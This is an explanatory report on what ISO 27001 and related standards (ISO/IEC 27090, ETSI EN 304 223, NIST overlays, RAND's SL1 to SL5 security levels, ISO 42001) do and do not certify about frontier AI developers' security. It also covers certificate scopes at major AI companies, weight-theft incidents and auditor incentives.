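| 8.2 Privileged access rights | included, for administrators of the support system | included, for the 20 staff who can copy the weights |
| 8.5 Secure authentication | included, password and phone code | included, hardware security keys |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | included, blocks bulk downloads of conversations | included, raises an alarm on large transfers from the cluster |
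| 8.22 Segregation of networks | included, no route to the cluster | included, no route from the office network to the weights |
| 8.28 Secure coding | excluded, the department writes no software | included, researchers write the programs that read the weights |
| Cap on outgoing data (the company's own control) | not listed | included, not yet implemented |

A customer who obtained the current Statement of Applicability could check the entry for secure coding. If an AI developer excludes that control because nobody in scope writes software, it has evidently left the people who build its models out of scope.

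The engineering work needed for the wider scope could also slow the company's research. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its work to raise security standards in the environments where it trains and evaluates its models had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

The register also conflicts with the company's claim on its website that nobody outside the group of 20 can copy the weights. A likelihood of 2 means the company considers theft unlikely but possible.

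### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC (2026) published a standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems and covers the whole life of a system.

The information security firm IsecT, which runs a website about ISO's security standards, describes the standard's contents in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026). The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft, prompt injection and attempts to find out what was in the training data. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. One clause deals with how mitigations interact with threats and with each other. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect.

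ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and sets no requirements that an auditor could check, so no certification body can certify a company against it. However, the rules for certification bodies let an ISO 27001 certificate name another standard as a source of the company's controls, provided the certificate makes clear that the company is not certified against that standard.

The hypothetical developer could use the new standard, ISO/IEC 27090, at two points in its ISMS. During the risk assessment, it could check whether each threat listed in the standard applies. When choosing controls, it could add measures that Annex A lacks, such as a check on incoming training data, to its Statement of Applicability. The certification body would then audit them like any other control the company had declared necessary. An auditor could not record a nonconformity just because the company had ignored ISO/IEC 27090,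 but could ask how an AI developer had assessed its risks without considering poisoned data.

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding insiders, design flaws, bugs and power failures. In an earlier post, *AI security standard 27090*, it also complained that the text underrepresents harm to people other than the system's owner. The gap on insiders matters because RAND's experts generally agreed that they were a significant source of risk, though it matters less to a company that already applies the staff controls in Annex A. The omission of harm to others is harder to make up for, because a company assessing its own risks may give little weight to what a thief could do to the public with its model.

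ISO/IEC started the project in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took four years to finish it. IsecT notes that an ISO standard normally takes three years or more, while AI risks and controls change constantly. In December 2026 the standard was less than two months old, so few certified companies can have worked it into their ISMS.

### The ETSI baseline and NIST's control overlays

ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, it includes requirements, marked "shall", as well as recommendations, marked "should". ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformity, so an auditor could check a developer against the standard.

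Some of these requirements address AI much more directly than anything in Annex A. Developers must keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and confine non-public training data to their training and development environments. They should log changes to system prompts and use independent security testers. But for weights, ETSI only requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. The invented developer and a national laboratory could interpret "proportionate" quite differently.

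ETSI refers to ISO 27001 in its principle on evaluating threats and managing risks. The two standards work well together because the ISMS provides the risk assessment, internal audits and management reviews, while the ETSI standard adds specific measures for AI systems. A company could also follow the ETSI standard without a certified ISMS.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has instead proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for AI. US federal agencies already use this catalogue. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with extra guidance, derived from a general baseline. It proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents working alone or together, and AI developers. An organisation that already uses the catalogue could then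 see what to change for AI without starting again.

These overlays took longer to appear than ETSI's standard. NIST planned to release its first public draft early in US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of a general overview and an overlay for predictive AI, and asked for comments by 13 February so that it could write the draft. When last updated that month, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), had only one finished publication, a March 2025 list of attacks on machine learning that predates the project.

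The overlay for developers would be most useful to a company that trains its own models. NIST (2025) proposed linking its existing controls to its guidance on secure AI development and on preventing misuse of powerful models, but said this depended on resources. Organisations could choose how much of the overlays to use.

### RAND's five security levels

All these documents help a developer work out what to protect, but they do not settle how capable an attacker it should be able to stop. RAND addressed that question in 2024 by defining five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights:

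| Level | Attacker the system should resist | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at once | multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals who make a moderate effort or attack opportunistically | weights kept only on servers, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
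| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything from SL1 and SL2. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry to build the levels. It estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 kinds of attack was for five grades of attacker. Where a measure was meant to stop a particular attack, RAND generally put it at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. It then adjusted the lists of measures in further discussions with the experts.

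The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which would fit the invented developer's group of 20, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

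SL2 would not support the developer's claim, because RAND's threat model for that level leaves out insiders. The claim covers the company's other 580 employees, so it needs at least SL3. It also covers foreign intelligence agencies, which would raise the requirement to SL4 or SL5. RAND's definitions of even those levels are more cautious than the claim. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state groups, and one at SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

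RAND looked only at the theft of weights. Its list of attacks leaves out poisoned training data and any prompt injection that does not lead to running unauthorised code. A developer could therefore reach a high RAND security level and still train on data that somebody had tampered with.

### What developers have said about their level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale to recommend a minimum security level for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. For a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities.

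These recommendations leave Google a lot of room. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures, and it expects its own measures to change. It can also go ahead with less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because that security matches the security of comparable models elsewhere. Google says its security may commonly exceed these minimums, but it does not state in the framework what level it has reached. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, found no details that made an earlier version of Google's security plans credible. It also judged that the security themes OpenAI had published sounded like "SL2 or slightly better". That judgment was based on public statements, so OpenAI's actual security could have been better or worse.

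Under an older version of its policy, Anthropic set itself a more ambitious target, an ASL-4 security standard that was supposed to stop states from stealing its weights. AI Lab Watch, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared this standard to RAND's SL5 and doubted that Anthropic would meet it in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress against the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap, but that they are "not hard commitments".

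In that roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It does not match this aim to a RAND level, and "most attackers" could fit almost any of the levels. By 1 July 2027 it wants to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements. It has also built a prototype of an isolated research environment, mainly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and put less effort into physical security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

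Anthropic's schedule is tight. It thinks AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and Google recommends SL3 or SL4 for models with roughly these abilities. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for the security improvements is mid-2027.

RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, are trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their March 2026 draft, an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The task force plans for an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion.

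The draft would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and cut off from the internet, where only approved code could run. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It started with measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and developing chips, because a developer that waited until it needed SL5 to begin them would be too late.

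### Why an ISO 27001 certificate corresponds to no level

RAND starts with an attacker and works out what would stop them, whereas an organisation using ISO 27001 decides for itself which attackers to worry about. RAND observed that general frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had moved towards letting organisations make such choices themselves. It warned that they could then reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security, which it considered a problem when a failure would affect the rest of society.

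RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) and ISO 27001 do not require the same measures. ISO 27001 requires every certified company to assess and document its risks, but RAND does not list a risk register until SL3. Multifactor authentication is an SL1 measure, but ISO 27001 does not make it compulsory. A certified company might therefore have an SL3 measure while lacking one from SL1. RAND names some outside standards, mostly from the US government, but its tables do not include ISO 27001. At SL3 it refers to NIST SP 800-171, which protects sensitive government information held by contractors, and at SL4 to FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services sold to federal agencies. At SL5 it calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

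RAND's higher levels also call for different evidence, which comes from people attacking the system. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, gives it the design and code, and has it test what an insider could do. At SL4, the company also stages its own attempts to steal the weights. A company seeking ISO 27001 certification could commission the same tests, but it could get its certificate without them.

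A frontier developer with a certificate might be at SL1 or SL4, and a customer would have to ask about the scope, the controls and the results of attack tests to estimate which. The customer could not ask for an SL3 certificate instead, because RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In a separate report, RAND sketched several ways to check compliance with AI security standards, including government enforcement and an industry consortium that would certify companies.

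## What a certificate proves, and what happened at certified companies

A customer of the invented developer gets a certificate, usually a PDF of a few pages, but not the developer's risk register or the auditors' report. The customer has to work out from the certificate what an outsider has vouched for.

### How to read a certificate

The certificate Google publishes for its advertising products is a good example. EY CertifyPoint (2025), Ernst & Young's certification company in Amsterdam, issued it on 10 May 2024 and reissued it on 30 June 2025. It expires on 14 May 2027, so the reissue updated the document without extending the three-year cycle.

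Anyone can print a certificate, so it matters which certification body issued it. Next to the issuer's name, a reader should look for an accreditation mark, normally the logo of an accreditation body with a number. The reader can then ask the accreditation body whether it recognises the issuer for ISO 27001, since a firm can be accredited for one standard and not another. Companies sometimes name both bodies when they announce a certificate, as Anthropic (2025) did for ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its issuer was Schellman Compliance, and the accreditation body was ANAB.

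EY CertifyPoint also names the rules it audited under, including the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, as amended in 2020. A certificate issued today should cite the 2024 edition, because the deadline for moving to it has passed.

The scope wording needs the most careful reading. EY CertifyPoint limits this certificate to 27 named Google advertising products, and only for enterprise customers. The next five pages list data centres and offices from Accra to Zurich. The list only shows where Google runs the ISMS for those 27 products, though it can make the certificate look as if it covers the whole company. An AI researcher who works in the Mountain View office is not in scope just because the office is listed.

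Google's certificate refers to a Statement of Applicability dated 3 January 2025, with all 93 Annex A controls in scope, but a reader can't tell from this how strictly Google applies each one. A customer could ask Google for that statement and any newer one, then compare them to see what Google has changed since the certificate.

EY CertifyPoint confirms that Google's information security management system (ISMS) complies with the requirements, but it does not promise that Google will keep anyone's data safe. At the foot of the certificate's first page, the firm explains that, because its auditors work from samples, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

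A PDF can also stay on a website after the certificate behind it has lapsed. IAF runs a database, CertSearch, where customers can check that a certificate is valid and get an alert if it is suspended, withdrawn or expires. The database has gaps, however. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, states in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not object when certification bodies in Germany stay out, and warns that publishing certificate data there may break accreditation law. A German certificate may therefore be valid even if it has no entry, but an entry marked "withdrawn" is strong evidence that it isn't.

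### What AI developers hold

Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface (API). It covers its consumer plans on a separate page. Customers can request the documents through its Trust Portal, but the list does not include the wording of the ISO 27001 certificate's scope.

The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise as a managed service that an organisation's staff reach through a web browser, a desktop program or a command line. This certification belongs to a different scheme, for cloud services that Texas state bodies use. A buyer of the commercial product is paying for the managed service, so an assessment would naturally concentrate on it.

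A certificate's scope can be narrower than the headline claim. OpenAI tells customers in its *Trust Portal* that its products are ISO 27001 certified, but further down it describes the certificate as covering the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities. The scope has probably grown since then. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and institutions. Six of them, including the coding tool Codex, are in scope for ISO 27001, SOC 2 Type II and a related privacy standard. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-service agents, are each in scope for only two of the three. The page does not list the free and personal ChatGPT plans or any research systems.

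OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, starting right after the previous report's period ended, so there is no untested gap between them. It covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI shows the certificate publicly, restricts the SOC 2 report to people with an account, and lists its Statement of Applicability among the portal's documents. A company may keep that statement private, so customers should read it when it is available.

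Google has many certificates, and their scopes differ. Google (2024) announced that its Gemini app had achieved ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SOC 3 compliance that year (a SOC 3 report is a short public version of a SOC 2 report). As of July 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and Generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, among its services in scope. EY CertifyPoint (2024) certified Firebase, a set of tools for building apps, with two AI products in scope, again only for enterprise customers.

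In *Is Google AI Studio ISO 27001/SOC2 certified?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user wdym was told that AI Studio, one of the routes to Google's models, had no ISO 27001 certificate and that organisations needing one should use Vertex AI. The answer is undated and may be out of date. Still, it shows that a certificate covers the service through which a customer reaches a model, so two customers can use the same model when only one of them is using a certified service.

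Microsoft's wording is broader. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* covers the ISMS behind Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure", under version 2024.01 of the Statement of Applicability. "Development" here refers to the online services. A customer would have to ask Microsoft whether it also covers the training of a model that one of these services uses.

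| Company | Certificates and reports | Named in the public scope | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO 27001, ISO 42001, SOC 2 Types I and II | commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | consumer plans are on a separate page; research systems not mentioned |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001, SOC 2 Type II | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, later also Codex and others | free and personal ChatGPT plans; research systems |
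| Google | ISO 27001, SOC 2, SOC 3 | Gemini app, Gemini services on Google Cloud, Firebase | AI Studio, according to its forum |
| Microsoft | ISO 27001 | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, with their development | whether model training counts as development |

### The scope gap

The companies in the table mostly describe their scope by naming services that customers buy. Customers ask about these services, and the standard lets each organisation set its own scope. However, such descriptions leave it unclear whether the certificate covers a frontier developer's most valuable secrets.

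Such a scope partly covers the model's weights. The machines that answer customers' questions must hold a copy, so an auditor of the API has some reason to check how the company protects those machines. But the risk assessment for a commercial service will concentrate on customers' information. The checkpoints from training, the copies that researchers experiment with and the code that produced them are on other machines, which the auditors may never examine.

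A company probably screens all its staff in the same way and runs one login system for everyone, so an audit of the commercial service also improves security for researchers outside the audit's scope. A customer can't tell from the scope how much they benefit.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a company and treat the result as if it covered the whole. They argue that an AI company can cause harm with a model it never offers to customers, so audits should cover the organisation, including internal use of AI systems and the security of research data.

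At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from internal files into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026.

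Google held an ISO 27001 certificate for its common infrastructure throughout that year. The certification cycle ran from 3 May 2021 to 14 May 2024, and its scope was limited to enterprise customers and "selected production infrastructure" (EY CertifyPoint, 2024). An engineer's files about chip design are not obviously within that scope. The certificate was therefore not false, but anyone who had taken "Google's infrastructure is certified" to mean that Google's AI secrets were safe would have been wrong.

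The copying began before the 2022 edition added data leakage prevention to Annex A. By August 2023, Google's Statement of Applicability covered all 93 controls, including that one. Nobody can tell from the certificate whether the control would have caught someone who moved text out through a notes application.

The other theft was at OpenAI, where a hacker got into the internal messaging systems early in 2023, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners.

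OpenAI's current ISO 27001 certificate cannot have been in force in its present form at the time of the incident, because it lists ChatGPT Edu, which the company launched in May 2024. Even the current wording would not help much, since it does not list the staff forum among its services. OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet separated customers' information from the company's own research, roughly as the certificate's scope does.

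### Whether certification changes anything

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, lists 96,709 ISO 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. ISO 27001 ranks fourth of the 16 standards in the summary, far behind the quality management standard, ISO 9001, which has about 1.47 million certificates. Humphries's much higher figure of half a million organisations included lapsed certificates. The survey probably misses some certificates, because its data come from the IAF database, which German certification bodies are not required to use.

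Although many organisations are certified, researchers have mostly studied their finances rather than whether they suffer fewer break-ins. Listed companies publish their accounts every quarter, while many break-ins never become public.

Studies of certification and financial performance have produced mixed results. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016), in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, found no significant improvement in the financial performance of certified firms. Podrecca and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, studied more than 100 companies listed in the United States and found that profitability and labour productivity improved with certification. The positive result is hard to interpret because companies choose whether and when to seek a certificate. A firm that is about to win large corporate customers has a reason to get certified and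 is also about to become more profitable.

A study of break-ins would face the same problem and two more. Serious breaches are rare, so the sample would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of uncertified companies have a serious breach in a given year and that certification really cuts this to 4%. A study with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the 5% significance level) would need about

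(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

companies in each group. The other problem is that a certified company, which has to check its own security, may find intrusions that an uncertified one would miss, and look worse in the data for that reason.

The evidence does not show whether certification prevents breaches. It is even harder to tell whether certification protects a developer's model weights, because only a handful of companies hold frontier models, too few for a statistical comparison.

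### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

An organisation that wants an ISO 27001 certificate chooses and pays its certification body. The best test of how such an arrangement affects auditors is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of pollution control in India.

The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

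The four economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They put about half of these, chosen at random, under a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no hold over their income.
- Independent engineers went back to measure 20% of the readings again.
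- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent engineers took measurements and found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

A clean report was weak evidence that a plant complied. Auditors passed 93% of plants, but only 41% were within the limit. Even if every plant within the limit passed, only 44% (41/93) of the plants that passed complied, compared with 41% of all plants.

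Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a plant and the average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Plants had evidently been paying for reports that let them go on polluting, and they cleaned up to some extent once they could no longer buy them.

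How far this carries over to ISO 27001 is debatable. The incentive is the same, since a certification body that fails too many clients may lose them to a competitor. Accreditation is supposed to counter that incentive, but it involves far fewer repeat checks. Hong Kong's rule requires at least one on-site evaluation of each auditor every three years, so an auditor who does 30 audits a year could complete 90 for each one that an evaluator watches. That is about 1%, compared with the 20% of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat. The evaluator also works for the same certification body as the auditor.

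ISO 27001 audits also differ from the Gujarat audits in important ways. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether a risk assessment is sound. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants for what the reports contained, whereas ISO 27001 is voluntary in most cases, and a company that disliked a strict, randomly assigned auditor could do without a certificate. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement.

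A central fund can easily reassign many auditors among hundreds of plants, but this would be harder in frontier AI, where there are few developers and few people who know how to examine one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Any auditor specializing in frontier developers would start out in that position.

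### The allegations against Delve

In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling the appearance of an audit. Delve makes software that uses AI agents to collect evidence and write reports for companies seeking SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve promised compliance in days instead of weeks or months, and that one of its founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

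IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a whistleblower's allegations that the start-up Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent its customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve has disputed aspects of the claims and described the situation as still unfolding.

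The allegations may turn out to be wrong or exaggerated, but the promise of speed is a reason for caution either way. Software can prepare documents in days, while a SOC 2 Type II report covers how well controls worked over a period of months.

If the account is accurate, a customer who received one of these reports would have had trouble noticing that it was fabricated, because a fabricated report can have the same layout, list of controls and clean result as an honest one. A customer can check the audit firm's licence or accreditation and whether its findings are plausible. Mondaq suggests being curious when an audit process finds no incidents at dozens or hundreds of companies. IANS adds that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable.

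Honest companies would suffer too, because a buyer who no longer believes SOC 2 reports will trust even the good ones less. A company then has less reason to pay for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust spread from one company to others and lasted for years.

### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can accept all of this and still have a good argument, because the realistic alternative for most buyers is no outside check.

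ISO 27001 sets a common minimum. A certified company has to write down its risks and audit its own security, and many companies have never done either. A small supplier that had no list of its own computers will be better off after getting certified, even if a determined intelligence agency could still get in.

Certification also brings an outside auditor back every year. The visits are short, but managers know the next one is coming and have to show what they did about the problems found at the last one. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A promise on a company's website comes with no scheduled outside check, and customers won't get an alert if the company stops keeping it.

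A certificate also gives buyers a document they can ask for and question. Mondaq defends the SOC framework on these grounds, calling it a valuable tool when auditors carry it out properly, and suggests that buyers find out which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. Buyers can ask the same questions about an ISO 27001 certificate. Without a certificate, each buyer would have to start with its own questionnaire, and the company would fill in hundreds of them without anybody checking the answers.

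A buyer who asked the invented developer about scope would learn that its certificate covers customer service but not the research staff or the training cluster. The buyer could then ask the company to add both at its next audit.

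## What ISO 42001 adds to ISO 27001

If the invented developer extended its ISO 27001 certificate to the research staff and the training cluster, as the buyer wants, the certificate would cover the machines that hold the model weights. Buyers would still learn almost nothing from it about how the model behaves, because ISO 27001 is about keeping information confidential, accurate and available. A model can give dangerous advice, or reject the wrong loan applicants, while every file behind it is secure.

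In December 2023, ISO and IEC published a separate standard for such problems, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO 42001). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage how it develops, provides or uses AI.

### The same clauses, a different subject

ISO (2023) wrote ISO 42001 to its common template for management system standards, which all share the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 therefore run in the same order as in ISO 27001, from scope to the correction of nonconformities. Certificates also follow the same three-year cycle. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, calls the two standards siblings because neither derives from the other.

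Under clause 4, the organisation works out its role with respect to each AI system. The invented developer produces its model and provides it to others, while a bank that buys access is a customer. The role affects which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy. If the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part, so the developer's head of customer service could sign the policy without involving the chief executive.

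The main difference is in clause 6. Under ISO 42001, as under ISO 27001, an organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat them and sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. But it must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. This means a company has to consider people who may never have dealt with it, whereas under ISO 27001 it can concentrate on how a leak would harm the company itself.

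Annex A of ISO 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives, the same count given in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The numbering starts at A.2 because A.1 is an introduction.

| Part | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | 3 | AI policy |
| A.3 | 2 | roles inside the organisation, reporting of concerns |
| A.4 | 5 | resources such as data, tools, computing power and people |
| A.5 | 4 | impact assessment |
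| A.6 | 9 | the life cycle of an AI system, from design to operation |
| A.7 | 5 | data |
| A.8 | 4 | information for users and other interested parties |
| A.9 | 3 | responsible use |
| A.10 | 3 | suppliers, customers and other third parties |

The organisation chooses among these controls and explains its choices in a Statement of Applicability, as it would for ISO 27001. Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide by a compliance vendor, warns that teams often mistake Annex A for a checklist to work through from top to bottom. Annex B gives about 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls, and Annex C lists AI-specific sources of risk, such as a model's performance drifting over time.

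### What an auditor would look for

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to define and document how it tests an AI system and the criteria for using those tests. For the invented developer's support assistant, an auditor would probably ask for the test plan, the latest results and the name of whoever approved the release, then check that the version in service is the one staff tested. If the plan required the assistant to answer 95% of 500 test questions correctly and it scored 93%, the auditor would want to know who released it anyway, and under what procedure. If the company had set its pass mark at 80%, the auditor would not question the same result, because ISO 42001 sets no pass mark of its own.

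Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. An auditor could pick a few training datasets and trace each one back to its source and forward to the models trained on it. A dataset with no recorded source would be a nonconformity. The auditor would have no reason under this control to judge the quality of the data, but the record would help the company trace poisoned data.

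Control A.3.3 requires a process through which people can report concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. Annex B suggests allowing confidential or anonymous reports and protecting those who make them. An auditor would learn more by asking researchers whether they know about the process and would use it than by reading the procedure. An empty log at a company with 600 staff could mean that they had no concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

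### Two companies with one certificate each

A company with an ISO 27001 certificate can reuse much of its existing system for ISO 42001, including its internal audits, management reviews and handling of nonconformities. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK first mapped the requirements of ISO 42001 onto its existing management systems, then aligned its ISO 27001 processes for data management and cybersecurity with the new standard.

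An organisation's ISO 27001 scope does not carry over to ISO 42001. BSI's *The Next Step for ISO/IEC 27001 Organizations* explains that ISO 42001 needs its own scope statement, and that the organisation must identify its AI systems, datasets and pipelines. BSI has an interest in recommending a second certification because it sells both, but two examples show that its point is sound.

Suppose a bank with a company-wide ISO 27001 certificate uses a model to decide on loans. The model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 420 of 1,000 from another, although both groups have equally good repayment records. Nobody has stolen or altered any information, so the bank could pass its ISO 27001 audit without anyone noticing the gap. ISO 42001 would require the bank to assess how the model affects applicants. A competent assessment would compare the approval rates and find that people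 in the second district were 30% less likely to get a loan. The bank would then have to decide how to respond, and the auditors could examine that decision.

Suppose a model team records the source of every dataset, tests every release and publishes its models' limitations, but keeps the weights on a shared server that all the company's staff can read. ISO 42001 includes security among the concerns an organisation should manage, and an honest impact assessment would cover what a thief could do with the model. But the standard's Annex A has no controls for access rights, encryption or network security, so an auditor would have far fewer security requirements to check the company against than under ISO 27001. The team could plausibly get its ISO 42001 certificate while the weights remained easy to steal.

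An AI developer that wants outsiders to check both its information security and its AI management needs both certificates, and the scope of each has to include the team that builds the model.

### Guidance on impact assessment

ISO 42001 requires impact assessments but leaves much of the method open. ISO and IEC filled this gap in May 2025 with ISO/IEC 42005. Because it is guidance, an organisation cannot get certified to it (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

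ISO (2025) recommends that an organisation first decide when to assess a system, who is responsible, and which uses are sensitive or restricted enough to need closer attention. The assessors then describe the system, its data and models, its intended and unintended uses, and the places and languages in which people will use it. They identify who is affected and weigh the benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse. Someone then approves the assessment, and the organisation keeps it under review. One annex contains a template, and another explains how to use the guidance with ISO 42001.

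When the bank fills in the section on unintended uses, it might find that branch staff have started using the model's scores to set interest rates, which nobody has tested. The section on affected people would cover applicants, and perhaps relatives who share their debts. These headings make it harder to overlook a problem, but the bank writes the assessment itself, and an assessor who never compared the two districts could fill in the whole template and miss the bias.

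### Rules for the bodies that certify

The third standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025 and applies to certification bodies. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, much as ISO/IEC 27006-1 does for ISO 27001.

ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. An audit team must know the controls in Annex A and the law on AI, and its members must collectively know the technology the client uses. These are modest demands for an audit of a frontier developer, since someone could meet the one-year requirement without having trained a large model.

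Team leaders should have gained their experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO 42001 audits. Few auditors had done so in 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, participation in three ISO 27001 audits can count instead. A client certified in December 2026 could therefore have a lead auditor whose experience is mostly in information security.

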